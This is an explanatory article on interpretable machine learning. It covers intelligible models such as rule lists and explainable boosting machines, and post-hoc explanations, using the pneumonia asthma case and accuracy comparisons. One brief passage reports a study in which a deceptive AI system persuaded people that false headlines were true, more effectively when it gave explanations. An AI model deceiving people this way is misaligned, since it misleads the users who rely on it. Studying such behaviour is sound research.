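# Intelligible Models and Post-Hoc Explanations: Making Machine-Learned Models Understandable to Users

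## Two ways to make a learned model understandable

A learned model is a computer program that turns facts about a case into a prediction, and whose workings come more from examples than from a programmer. A bank that wants to forecast which borrowers will repay gives a learning algorithm the records of past loans and their outcomes. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the predictions fit those outcomes as closely as it can make them. The model then takes facts about a new applicant, such as income or the number of late payments, which researchers call *features*, and returns a score. Nobody wrote down reasons for the score, and often nobody can find them by inspecting the model. The field that tries to supply these reasons is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Its two broad strategies are to train a model simple enough for people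 to read, and to leave a complex model as it is and explain it afterwards.

Some learned models fit on an index card, as a list of questions with points for each answer. A deep neural network, by contrast, passes the features through many layers of arithmetic, where each intermediate number combines many earlier ones, and it can have millions of parameters, or far more. An engineer could read every parameter and still not know why one applicant scored higher than another. Other models are opaque because the company that owns them sells the predictions but keeps the model secret. The term *black box* covers both kinds of model.

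Much of the difficulty appears even in a model with two features. Suppose a lender's model uses only two yes/no facts about an applicant, whether income is high and whether the credit history is long. The lender approves any loan that scores 0.5 or more.

| High income | Long credit history | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | decline |
| yes | no | 0.3 | decline |
| no | yes | 0.3 | decline |
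| yes | yes | 0.8 | approve |

Either fact alone adds 0.1 to the score. Both together add 0.6, three times the sum of their separate effects. The effect of a high income therefore depends on the applicant's history: it adds 0.1 if the history is short and 0.5 if it is long. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it makes even a four-row model hard to summarize in a sentence.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

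Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of cases that they hold back during training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when test accuracy doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. He notes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability is unnecessary.

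A model can score well and still not do what people want, for several reasons. Sometimes the objective is wrong. Lipton's example is a hiring algorithm, which should weigh productivity, ethics and legality, but nobody knows how to express ethics or legality as a number to maximise. The developer trains the model on what the records contain, so a perfect score shows only that the model agrees with the records.

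A missing feature can do as much damage. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because asthma patients got faster and more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. But the model had no feature for treatment, so asthma served as a proxy for it. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that had kept asthma patients alive. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) points out that the model was highly accurate on its test set. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so testing on them would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could read the model would have spotted it at once.

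Conditions can also change after training. *Explainable AI*, Davey's (2017) interview with Weld, describes an image classifier whose training photographs showed only brown and black dogs. It may classify a picture of a white dog as containing no dog, with high confidence. Weld calls such errors "unknown unknowns" because the high confidence gives people no reason to check. Sometimes using the model changes the conditions. Lipton observes that people can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This lowers their debt ratio without making them more likely to repay, so the ratio becomes less predictive as more people do it.

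A test score will miss faults that the test data share with the training data. Someone with outside knowledge has to catch these faults, and to do so they need some view of what the model is doing. This does not show that every model needs an explanation.

### An intelligible model, or a simpler account of a black box

Weld and Bansal divide the ways of providing that view into two kinds. In the first, the developer trains an *intelligible model*, whose workings a person can read. Their simplest example is a linear model over a few well-understood features, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Additive models, which replace the weights with curves, are a more powerful relative. Because the reader sees the model itself, there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. However, intelligible models aren't always as accurate as neural networks, particularly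 on images and text, where the raw inputs are thousands of pixels or words.

In the second approach, the developer keeps whichever model predicts best and maps it to a simpler one that people can inspect. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, and when the simpler model imitates the black box's outputs, researchers call it a *surrogate*. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction. The approach works for any model, even one that the explainer can only query from outside. But the explanation necessarily differs from what the black box computes, which raises the question of how a user can know that it captures the essence of the decision and leaves out nothing important. Weld and Bansal call this a "central conundrum" and propose letting users question the system until they are satisfied.

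Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees the conundrum as a reason to avoid post-hoc explanation entirely when the stakes are high. She thinks explaining black boxes in criminal justice or healthcare is likely to perpetuate bad practice, because it makes an opaque model acceptable where a readable one could have done the job. Her argument depends on a readable model being good enough. If one predicts as well as the black box, there seems to be little reason to use the black box, but if none does, a ban on post-hoc explanation leaves a choice between a readable model that predicts less well and a black box with no explanation.

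Lipton does not clearly favor either route. He points out that people are black boxes who give post-hoc explanations, and that we find these useful even though the processes by which we decide and those by which we explain may be quite distinct. But he warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have credited their choices to "leadership" or "originality" when the pattern of choices suggested racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes a model's explanations until users like them could, deliberately or not, make them similarly misleading. Lipton also denies that a model is understandable merely because it belongs to a simple family. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

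*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the two-way division, separating intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explainability, and still describes interpretability as an "ill-defined concept". Practitioners don't use the terms consistently either. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners from industry and academia. Ten took "explainability" to mean accounting for a model's output, regardless of how the model works internally, and ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding those internal workings, regardless of the output.

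### What it takes to understand a model

The stricter of the two main candidate definitions is *simulatability*. In Lipton's version, a person should be able to use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Weld and Bansal's looser version requires only that a user can easily predict the output for a given input. The loan model meets both versions because a person can read the score from the table at a glance.

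Weld and Bansal prefer a different test, the ability to answer "what if" questions. A model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a *change* to a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Later discussions often omit the second half of this definition, which Weld and Bansal include because they want people to control models as well as understand them. Anyone who can simulate a model can answer its what-if questions by simulating it before and after the change, but someone who can answer those questions may not be able to simulate it. For example, a model might rate the mood of a film review by adding up evidence from thousands of words. That sum is too long to do by hand, but a user can look up the weight on "dreadful" and see how strongly, and in which direction, the word changes the total.

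A large model can therefore pass the what-if test even if it fails simulatability, provided that its parts act separately. When features interact, the effect of changing one depends on the others. In the loan model, the user can't answer "What if this applicant had a high income?" without knowing the applicant's credit history. In a model with fifty interacting features, the user might need to know the other forty-nine.

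Lipton also describes *decomposability*, which requires each input, parameter and step of the model to make sense by itself. He warns against relying on it too much, because a weight depends on which other features the model includes. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or weak immunity. Without them, vaccination may serve as a marker for frail patients, and the model then links the vaccine to more flu. A reader who understands the model perfectly could still wrongly conclude from that weight that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

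Researchers can turn both main definitions into experiments. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses *forward simulation*, in which people predict the model's output for an input, and *counterfactual simulation*, in which they predict its output for an edited version of an input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, apply counterfactual simulation to language models. A participant sees a yes/no question and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a variant of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

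### Short accounts and faithful ones

A complete account of the loan model has four rows. With twenty yes/no features, it would have 1,048,576 rows, too many for anyone to read. Explainers therefore simplify, and Weld and Bansal see a central tension between keeping an explanation concise and keeping it accurate. This accuracy, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model does, is usually called *fidelity*.

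Two possible simplifications of the loan model make its scores less accurate but still get all four decisions right. One is a points system, which adds a fixed value for each fact. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the best-fitting version starts at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for a high income and 0.3 for a long history. This gives scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, each off by 0.1. The other is a rule that gives 0.8 to applicants with both a high income and a long history and 0.25 to everyone else. Its scores are off by at most 0.05.

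Someone who checked only the decisions would therefore judge both accounts completely faithful. But the points system values a high income at 0.3, which is wrong for every applicant, since the real value is either 0.1 or 0.5. The rule does better on scores and on most what-if questions, though it implies that an applicant with neither fact would gain nothing from acquiring one, when the true gain is 0.1. Here the shorter account is also more faithful, because its form suits the model. How much fidelity is lost depends on the kind of simplification and on whether the user cares about decisions, scores or the effects of changes.

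Still, there is a floor. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model $f$ by $K(f)$, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs. He then asks for the smallest error that any explanation $g$ of complexity at most $k$ can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{g:\,K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ can be the largest disagreement between $f$ and $g$ on any input. This error is above zero whenever $k$ is smaller than $K(f)$, because a simpler program that agreed with the model on every input would be a program for the model shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

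In the theorem, $K(f)$ measures the complexity of the model's behaviour, and a model can be much bigger than its behaviour requires. If a network with a million parameters computed the loan table, the table's four rows would explain it exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that the unavoidable disagreements fall on inputs that will occur in practice. And $K(f)$ is in general impossible to compute, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much fidelity a one-page summary must lose.

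One way to ease the tension is to explain a single prediction (a *local explanation*) instead of the whole model (a *global explanation*). For example, the applicant with a high income and a short credit history scored 0.3. The explanation "The lender declined because your credit history is short; with a long one you would have scored 0.8" is brief and exactly true for that applicant. But it is false for the applicant with neither a high income nor a long history, who would reach only 0.3 by gaining a long history. Rao proves more generally that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and stay accurate within its region. Short explanations rarely include their limits, though, so a reader may apply one outside that region.

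### What psychology adds

When an explanation has to omit details, it helps to know which ones people want. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and criticized most researchers in explainable AI for relying on their own intuitions instead. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened nearly always mean why P *rather than Q*, even if they don't mention Q, the "foil". They also expect the explainer to pick one or two causes that matter given what they already believe, rather than present the complete cause.

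Miller illustrates the point with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small creatures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. The user might then ask why it labelled another picture a beetle rather than a fly. In Miller's table both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger, so the only useful answer is that the beetle has two eyes and the fly has five. A list of the beetle's features in order of general importance could easily put the legs first, which wouldn't answer the question.

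A foil also helps justify a shorter explanation by letting it leave out whatever P and Q have in common. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the view that all causal questions are contrastive, but notes that David-Hillel Ruben doubts this and suggests that traditional theories of explanation could handle the contrast anyway. Whichever view is right, explaining one contrast is easier than explaining a whole model.

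Psychologists have also found, less comfortably for the field, that explaining a claim makes people believe it more. Derek Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), covers studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it themselves. Koehler proposes that they temporarily assume the claim is true, look at how well it fits the evidence, and neglect the alternatives while doing so.

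Users of a model mostly receive explanations rather than invent them, so *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) is a closer test. In its first experiment, 130 people read five claims, for example that the Black Death ended mainly through quarantine. Half of them also read a few sentences on how that would have worked. Average confidence in the claims was about 59 out of 100 without the explanation and 70 with it. In a second experiment, 52 people rated a speaker who explained his claim as a more reliable source than one who did not, at 58 against 45.

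An explanation can reasonably make a user more confident in a claim, since someone who can explain a claim may well know more about it, and a good mechanism is some evidence. But explanations can also raise confidence in bad claims. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that an AI system that labelled false headlines as true raised people's belief in them, and raised it further when it added an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations from language models made users more confident in the answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A user's increased confidence is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has worked.

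### Who is asking

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that asking whether a system is interpretable is incomplete without specifying to whom. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish people by their goals and knowledge. Developers know the technology but often little about medicine or lending. The reverse is true of the doctors and bankers who use a model's output, while patients and customers may know little about either. The paper adds a fourth group, auditors and compliance officers, who are close to developers in their interest in a model's general behaviour. One person can hold several of these roles, but each role comes with different questions.

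A *developer* looks for faults. With the loan model, she would want to know why a high income counts five times as much for applicants with a long history, and whether that reflects how people repay or a quirk in the old records. She needs a global view that puts fidelity ahead of brevity, and she has the time and training to use it.

The *decision-maker* has to accept or overrule the model's advice on one case. A loan officer with an applicant at 0.3 needs to learn that the short credit history made the difference, and would gain little from an explanation of the whole model. The officer may know that the applicant has just moved from abroad and that the old credit records did not transfer. This kind of local explanation is useful only if it helps the officer tell good advice from bad. The evidence above suggests that an explanation can easily make advice more persuasive without helping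 the officer judge it.

The *person affected* wants to know why the decision went against them, whether it rests on an error, and what would change it. In some places, the law governs what they must be told. The applicant with a high income would need a longer credit history, which takes years to build. For the applicant with neither a high income nor a long credit history, no single change is enough, and an explanation that mentioned only income would lead them to seek a raise that leaves the score at 0.3.

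The same explanation can also help some recipients more than others. Hong and Roth used two language models, one weaker and one stronger, as stand-ins for users and had them predict another model's answers. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and the stronger model's by about 0.15. The stronger model gained less largely because it could already predict much of the behaviour unaided. Choosing between the two routes does not remove this problem. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for combining explanation methods, states that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account "automatically satisfies the recipient's need".

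## Building a model that people can read

A developer who wants a readable model must choose its form before training it, and the form determines which patterns a reader can see. The simplest form is the linear model, which is easy to read only when it is sparse, meaning nearly all available features have a weight of zero. Rudin supports sparse models with the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A *point score* is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so a nurse or loan officer can add them up by hand. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) mentions two methods, SLIM and RiskSLIM, that learn such scores from data.

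A point score can't represent an interaction like the one between income and credit history in the loan model, because a point counts the same for everyone. Decision trees and rule lists can represent such interactions. A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. A three-line rule list reproduces the loan model exactly: if income is high and the credit history is long, the score is 0.8; otherwise, if either is true, it is 0.3; otherwise, it is 0.2.

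Rule lists can be as accurate as much larger models. Rudin describes one that the CORELS algorithm produced to predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail. Its three rules use only age and the number of past crimes. The list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 inputs per person.

Rules are less suited to gradual effects. The risk of dying from pneumonia rises over several decades of age, but a rule can only represent it as a jump at a cutoff. Zhao and Welsch's method searches for the most informative cutoffs. In data on patients with a liver disease, it chose a bilirubin level of 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above that level, 58.1% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35.0% of all patients. A doctor can understand this rule immediately, but the cutoff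 is far above the normal range, which ends at 1.2 mg/dL, and a patient at 5.9 hardly differs from one at 6.0. Zhao and Welsch warn readers not to treat the cutoffs as diagnostic thresholds.

### Adding up curves

*Generalized additive models*, or GAMs, handle gradual effects by replacing each weight of a linear model with a curve, called a *shape function*. The curve for age gives the amount that each age adds to the prediction, and it can rise, level off or fall. A plain GAM has no interactions, so Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features:

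$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant called the intercept, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $P$ is the set of selected feature pairs. Each $f_{ij}$ is a surface that gives the joint contribution of features $i$ and $j$. The link function $g$ sets the scale on which the contributions are added. A model of a quantity, such as a price, can add them directly. A model of a yes/no outcome usually adds them as log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and converts the total into a probability $p$.

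Lou and colleagues stop at pairs because a reader can view a pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. Two features need a pair term only if adding a separate curve for each can't capture their joint effect. In Lou and colleagues' example, $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$, the features $x_1$ and $x_3$ don't need one, because the logarithm equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, which is a sum of two curves. The product $x_2 x_3$ can't be split this way, so it needs a pair term.

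### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a fast implementation of Lou and colleagues' method in the open-source package InterpretML. Training starts by sorting the values of each numerical feature into intervals, called bins. The default maximum is 1,024 bins per feature, according to InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. The program keeps a table for each feature with one number per bin, all starting at zero.

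Suppose that the program has to learn the loan model's four scores from equally common kinds of applicant. It starts by predicting the average, 0.4, for everyone. The remaining errors, or residuals, are −0.2 for applicants with neither fact in their favour, −0.1 for those with only one, and +0.4 for those with both. The program takes income first and fits a tiny tree with one cut, between low and high. The average residual is −0.15 on the low side and +0.15 on the high side. The program multiplies these amounts by a learning rate, 0.04 by default, and adds the results, −0.006 and +0.006, to the income table. Then it recalculates the residuals, does the same for credit history, and returns to income. Each visit closes 4% of the remaining gap, so the income values reach about ±0.13 after 50 visits and eventually settle at ±0.15.

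With real data, successive trees cut a feature in different places, and the many small steps add up to a curve. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, also sums small trees, but it is a black box because each tree can use several features, so the total can't be separated into one curve per feature. According to InterpretML's guide, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, InterpretML cycles through the features in small steps so that their order doesn't matter and correlated features distort each other's curves less. It holds back 15% of the training data and stops when more steps no longer reduce the error on that portion.

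The program repeats the fit on different random subsets of the data and averages the tables, a method called *bagging*. Averaging makes the curves steadier, and the spread among the repeats provides error bars. InterpretML's reference page lists the default as 16 repeats, while its tuning advice lists 14 and reports diminishing returns beyond that.

The program chooses pairs after it has learned the single-feature curves. A model with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, and fitting a full surface for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a shortcut called FAST. For each pair, it places one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all positions for the two cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best positions reduce the squared error. In the loan model, the single-feature stage ends with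 the same scores as the points system described earlier, each off by 0.1. The four quadrants match the four kinds of applicant, so a pair term removes all the error. By default, the program keeps nine pairs for every ten features and trains their surfaces in the same small steps, with at most 64 bins per feature.

### Reading the curves

An EBM makes a prediction by looking up one number in each table and adding them to the intercept. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* illustrates this with a toy dataset of three records, each with a country and a number. The intercept is 450. For the record with Fiji and the number 8, the model adds 84.55 for Fiji and 15.45 for the 8, for a prediction of 550. The graphs shown to users plot these same numbers, so the explanation can't differ from the calculation.

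But a reader can still misinterpret the graphs, because a model with pair terms has more than one correct description. The loan model's score is

$$0.2 + 0.1\,\text{income} + 0.1\,\text{history} + 0.4\,(\text{income} \times \text{history})$$

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A reader of this formula might conclude that income matters little. The same four scores also follow from two other formulas, with different effects for income:

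| Pair term | Constant | Effect of high income | Effect of long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 if both are true | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.4 if at least one is true | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.1 if the two agree, −0.1 if they differ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this problem affects additive models with interactions in general. They also found contradictions between different descriptions of the same model on real datasets. They propose counting as an interaction only what the single features cannot account for. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of the pair table into the single-feature curves, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero, without changing the model's predictions. For the loan model, this produces the last row of the table, where the single-feature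 part is the points system again and the pair term is exactly the points system's error.

The averages depend on who is in the data. Income has an effect of 0.1 for applicants with a short history and 0.5 for those with a long one, so its centred effect is 0.3 when the two groups are equally common. If only one applicant in five had a long history, regardless of income, the centred effect would be 0.18. The lender's scores would be the same, but the graph for income would be flatter. A reader therefore needs to know both the convention and the population used to produce a graph.

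On the log-odds scale, the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts for different patients, even without any pair term. In a model with a baseline of −2.2, a probability of about 10%, a feature that adds one point raises the probability to 23%, an increase of 13 percentage points. For a patient already at 23%, the same contribution raises it to 45%, an increase of 22 percentage points. A user can read the change in log odds from one curve, but needs the patient's total score to work out the change in probability.

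### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted deaths most accurately. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes. The AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

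The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients. Another program in the study, which learned readable rules, had already produced a misleading rule that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This pattern arose from the extra care these patients received, as hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care.

The networks had learned from similar records, so the researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about faults they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe in the data, and nobody could inspect the networks to find out. The project went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model also gave asthma a negative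 weight, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and described each with 46 features. The model's graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records contained a zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had coded normal rates that way.

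To repair the asthma fault, developers can set the term's contribution to zero or have an expert redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average risk score. Either repair will probably make the model score slightly worse on the test patients, because they had received the same intensive care. The records contain few asthma patients who went without that care, so the expert has to use medical judgement to decide how high the redrawn line should go.

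Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature instead, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. The retrained model would probably link the benefit to the specialist's care and show that asthma itself is dangerous. This works only if the hospital recorded such visits and enough asthma patients went without them for the algorithm to separate the two effects.

Editing a model can also leave part of a pattern in place when other features carry it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack from their answers to a health survey. With a single cutoff for both sexes, it detected 75.4% of the affected women and 89.0% of the affected men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term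 that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features still separated women from men. A more careful edit, which also adjusted the starting score for each sex, reduced it to 1.0 point. Using a separate cutoff for each sex did about as well and also worked for XGBoost, so the researchers didn't need a readable model to close the gap, although it showed them where the gap came from.

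### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, which she says are not necessarily less accurate than complex ones. When the data are tables of meaningful features, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and then reprocessing the data. The most accurate models after this process were sparse.

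Rudin adds that an explanation of a black box can match its predictions while being wrong about how it produced them. Most models of rearrest use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the datasets she has studied. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite well by using race, and wrongly give race as the reason for a defendant's score. She thinks the news organization ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

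Opaque models also create practical difficulties. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's position also draws support from the *Rashomon effect*, statisticians' term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. A readable model may be among the best ones, though a developer has to look for it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 people from a 2022 American health survey and found that all ten AUCs lay between 0.8395 and 0.8440. Two of the models were *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table without further training. The EBM scored 0.8430, level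 with XGBoost. One foundation model, TabICL, scored 0.8440 and the other, TabPFN v2, scored 0.8395, although the researchers gave TabPFN v2 only samples of the training data. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. When the researchers added an earlier finding of heart disease and a chest scan, two features that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis, every model's score rose by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. But this was an easy test for readable models. Plain logistic regression scored 0.8405, so the data contained little complicated structure for a black-box model to use.

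Not all researchers who work on readable models share Rudin's confidence. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, write that inherently interpretable models "can sacrifice performance" and present EBMs as a compromise. Zhao and Welsch's comparison supports them, since XGBoost beat an EBM without pair terms on all six of their classification datasets. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a benchmark from InterpretML's documentation that is more favourable to EBMs. The table gives AUCs from the three comparisons.

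| Source | Task | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Welsch, EBM without pair terms | German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| | Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| | Adult (income) | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| | Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Liyanage and Thayasivam, from InterpretML | Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| | Adult (income) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
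| | Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8430 |

XGBoost's largest lead over an EBM is 0.023, on the German credit data. Given 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower, XGBoost would rank about 815 correctly and the EBM about 792. On heart disease, the two comparisons have different winners. XGBoost's score differs by 0.057 between them, more than the gap between the two models in either comparison. Data splits and settings can evidently matter as much as the type of model.

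Pair terms account for some of the variation. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained EBMs with and without them. On bicycle rental data, adding pair terms cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, probably because the effects of features such as the time of day depend on other features. On a version of the Adult data, it raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of problem she has, but she can find out with little effort by training a black box as a benchmark, a use of black boxes that Rudin accepts.

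In these comparisons, a good additive model loses at most about 0.02 of AUC on tables with meaningful features, and the larger losses come from EBMs without pair terms. A lender or hospital that handles many cases might care about a difference of 0.02. But a model can also score higher on a test set by learning faults like the asthma pattern, so a small lead is weak grounds for choosing a model that nobody can check. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems may need a black box, though she had not met one in her own work. She expects business incentives to be a bigger obstacle than mathematics, since a company that charges for each prediction can't easily make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

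### When readable models become hard to read

Additive models remain accurate with thousands of features, but they have too many graphs for anyone to read them all. In their second study, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.783, about the same as boosted trees, but it had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers therefore presented only the six terms that contributed most to that patient's risk.

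The first patient's predicted probability of returning was 93%. Getting there from the baseline rate of 8.9% takes about 5 points of log odds, and the six terms add up to about 1.5. The six graphs are exact, but they account for only about 30% of the rise, and the rest is spread over terms the reader doesn't see. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain the prediction. A short summary of a large readable model leaves things out, much as a post-hoc explanation does, but the reader can look up the rest in the model.

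That patient's top four terms also show how correlated features weaken what-if reasoning. They count the patient's hospital stays in total and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. One fewer recent stay would change all four counts, so a reader can't see its full effect on any single curve.

Correlation also makes the curves partly arbitrary. In InterpretML's toy dataset, the only record from Fiji is also the only one with the number 8. The model must add 100 for that record, but nothing in the data determines how to divide the 100 between the two features. Training assigned 84.55 to Fiji. A model that assigned nothing to Fiji and the full 100 to the number 8, with suitable changes elsewhere, would fit all three records just as well, and its graph would show that the country has no effect. Real features rarely overlap so completely, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature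 can change the graphs of the others. This is one reason they caution against reading the graphs as causes and effects.

Correlated features can also produce false pair terms. Lou and colleagues point out that if $x_1$ closely tracks $x_3$, an interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ can look like one between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Constraints can also hide a problem. If a developer requires during training that risk never falls as some feature rises, the algorithm can shift the forbidden pattern into a correlated feature. InterpretML therefore recommends adjusting the curve after training to meet the requirement.

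Even a single curve can be hard to interpret when it is jagged. The age curve in the pneumonia model is flat until 50 and then climbs, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. They suspect the drop after 100 is noise, because the data contain very few patients that old. Weld and Bansal suggest instead that patients who reach 100 may get more aggressive care. People can question such details when a model is readable, but they may also try to explain details that are only noise.

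Software settings can change the details too. Since February 2024, InterpretML's default training has included extra smoothing and has taken additional steps on the features that most reduce the error, instead of strictly going through the features in turn. The documentation warns that this may change the graphs. Smoother curves can also make a model less accurate. When Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia data with splines, a traditional kind of smooth curve, the curves lost detail and the model's accuracy was close to that of logistic regression.

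Fang and colleagues address the problem by calculating a confidence interval around each curve, to show how far it might move if someone retrained the model on new data. To make the mathematics work, they average the trees instead of summing them. Their guarantees assume that the true effects are additive and never change too steeply, so the intervals don't cover pair terms, which are often the hardest parts to read. Koike argues that the surfaces in EBMs are too irregular for experts to check against what they know, and proposes a model in which every surface is a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 of these surfaces, the model's error on the bicycle data was 66.0, much better than that of an EBM without pair terms but clearly worse than the 49.4 of an EBM with irregular surfaces.

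All these models need features that mean something individually, such as age or blood pressure. The brightness of one pixel doesn't qualify, because if the camera moves slightly, the same pixel shows a different part of the scene. A curve for that pixel wouldn't explain why the model recognized a dog. Text is a little easier because a word has some meaning by itself, but "not" can reverse the meaning of the words around it, and a sum of separate contributions misses that. Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a model reason from similar past cases. Such a model can show users which cases it relied on, but it doesn't give them curves they could use to predict the effect of a change.

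## LIME: explaining one prediction with a simple local model

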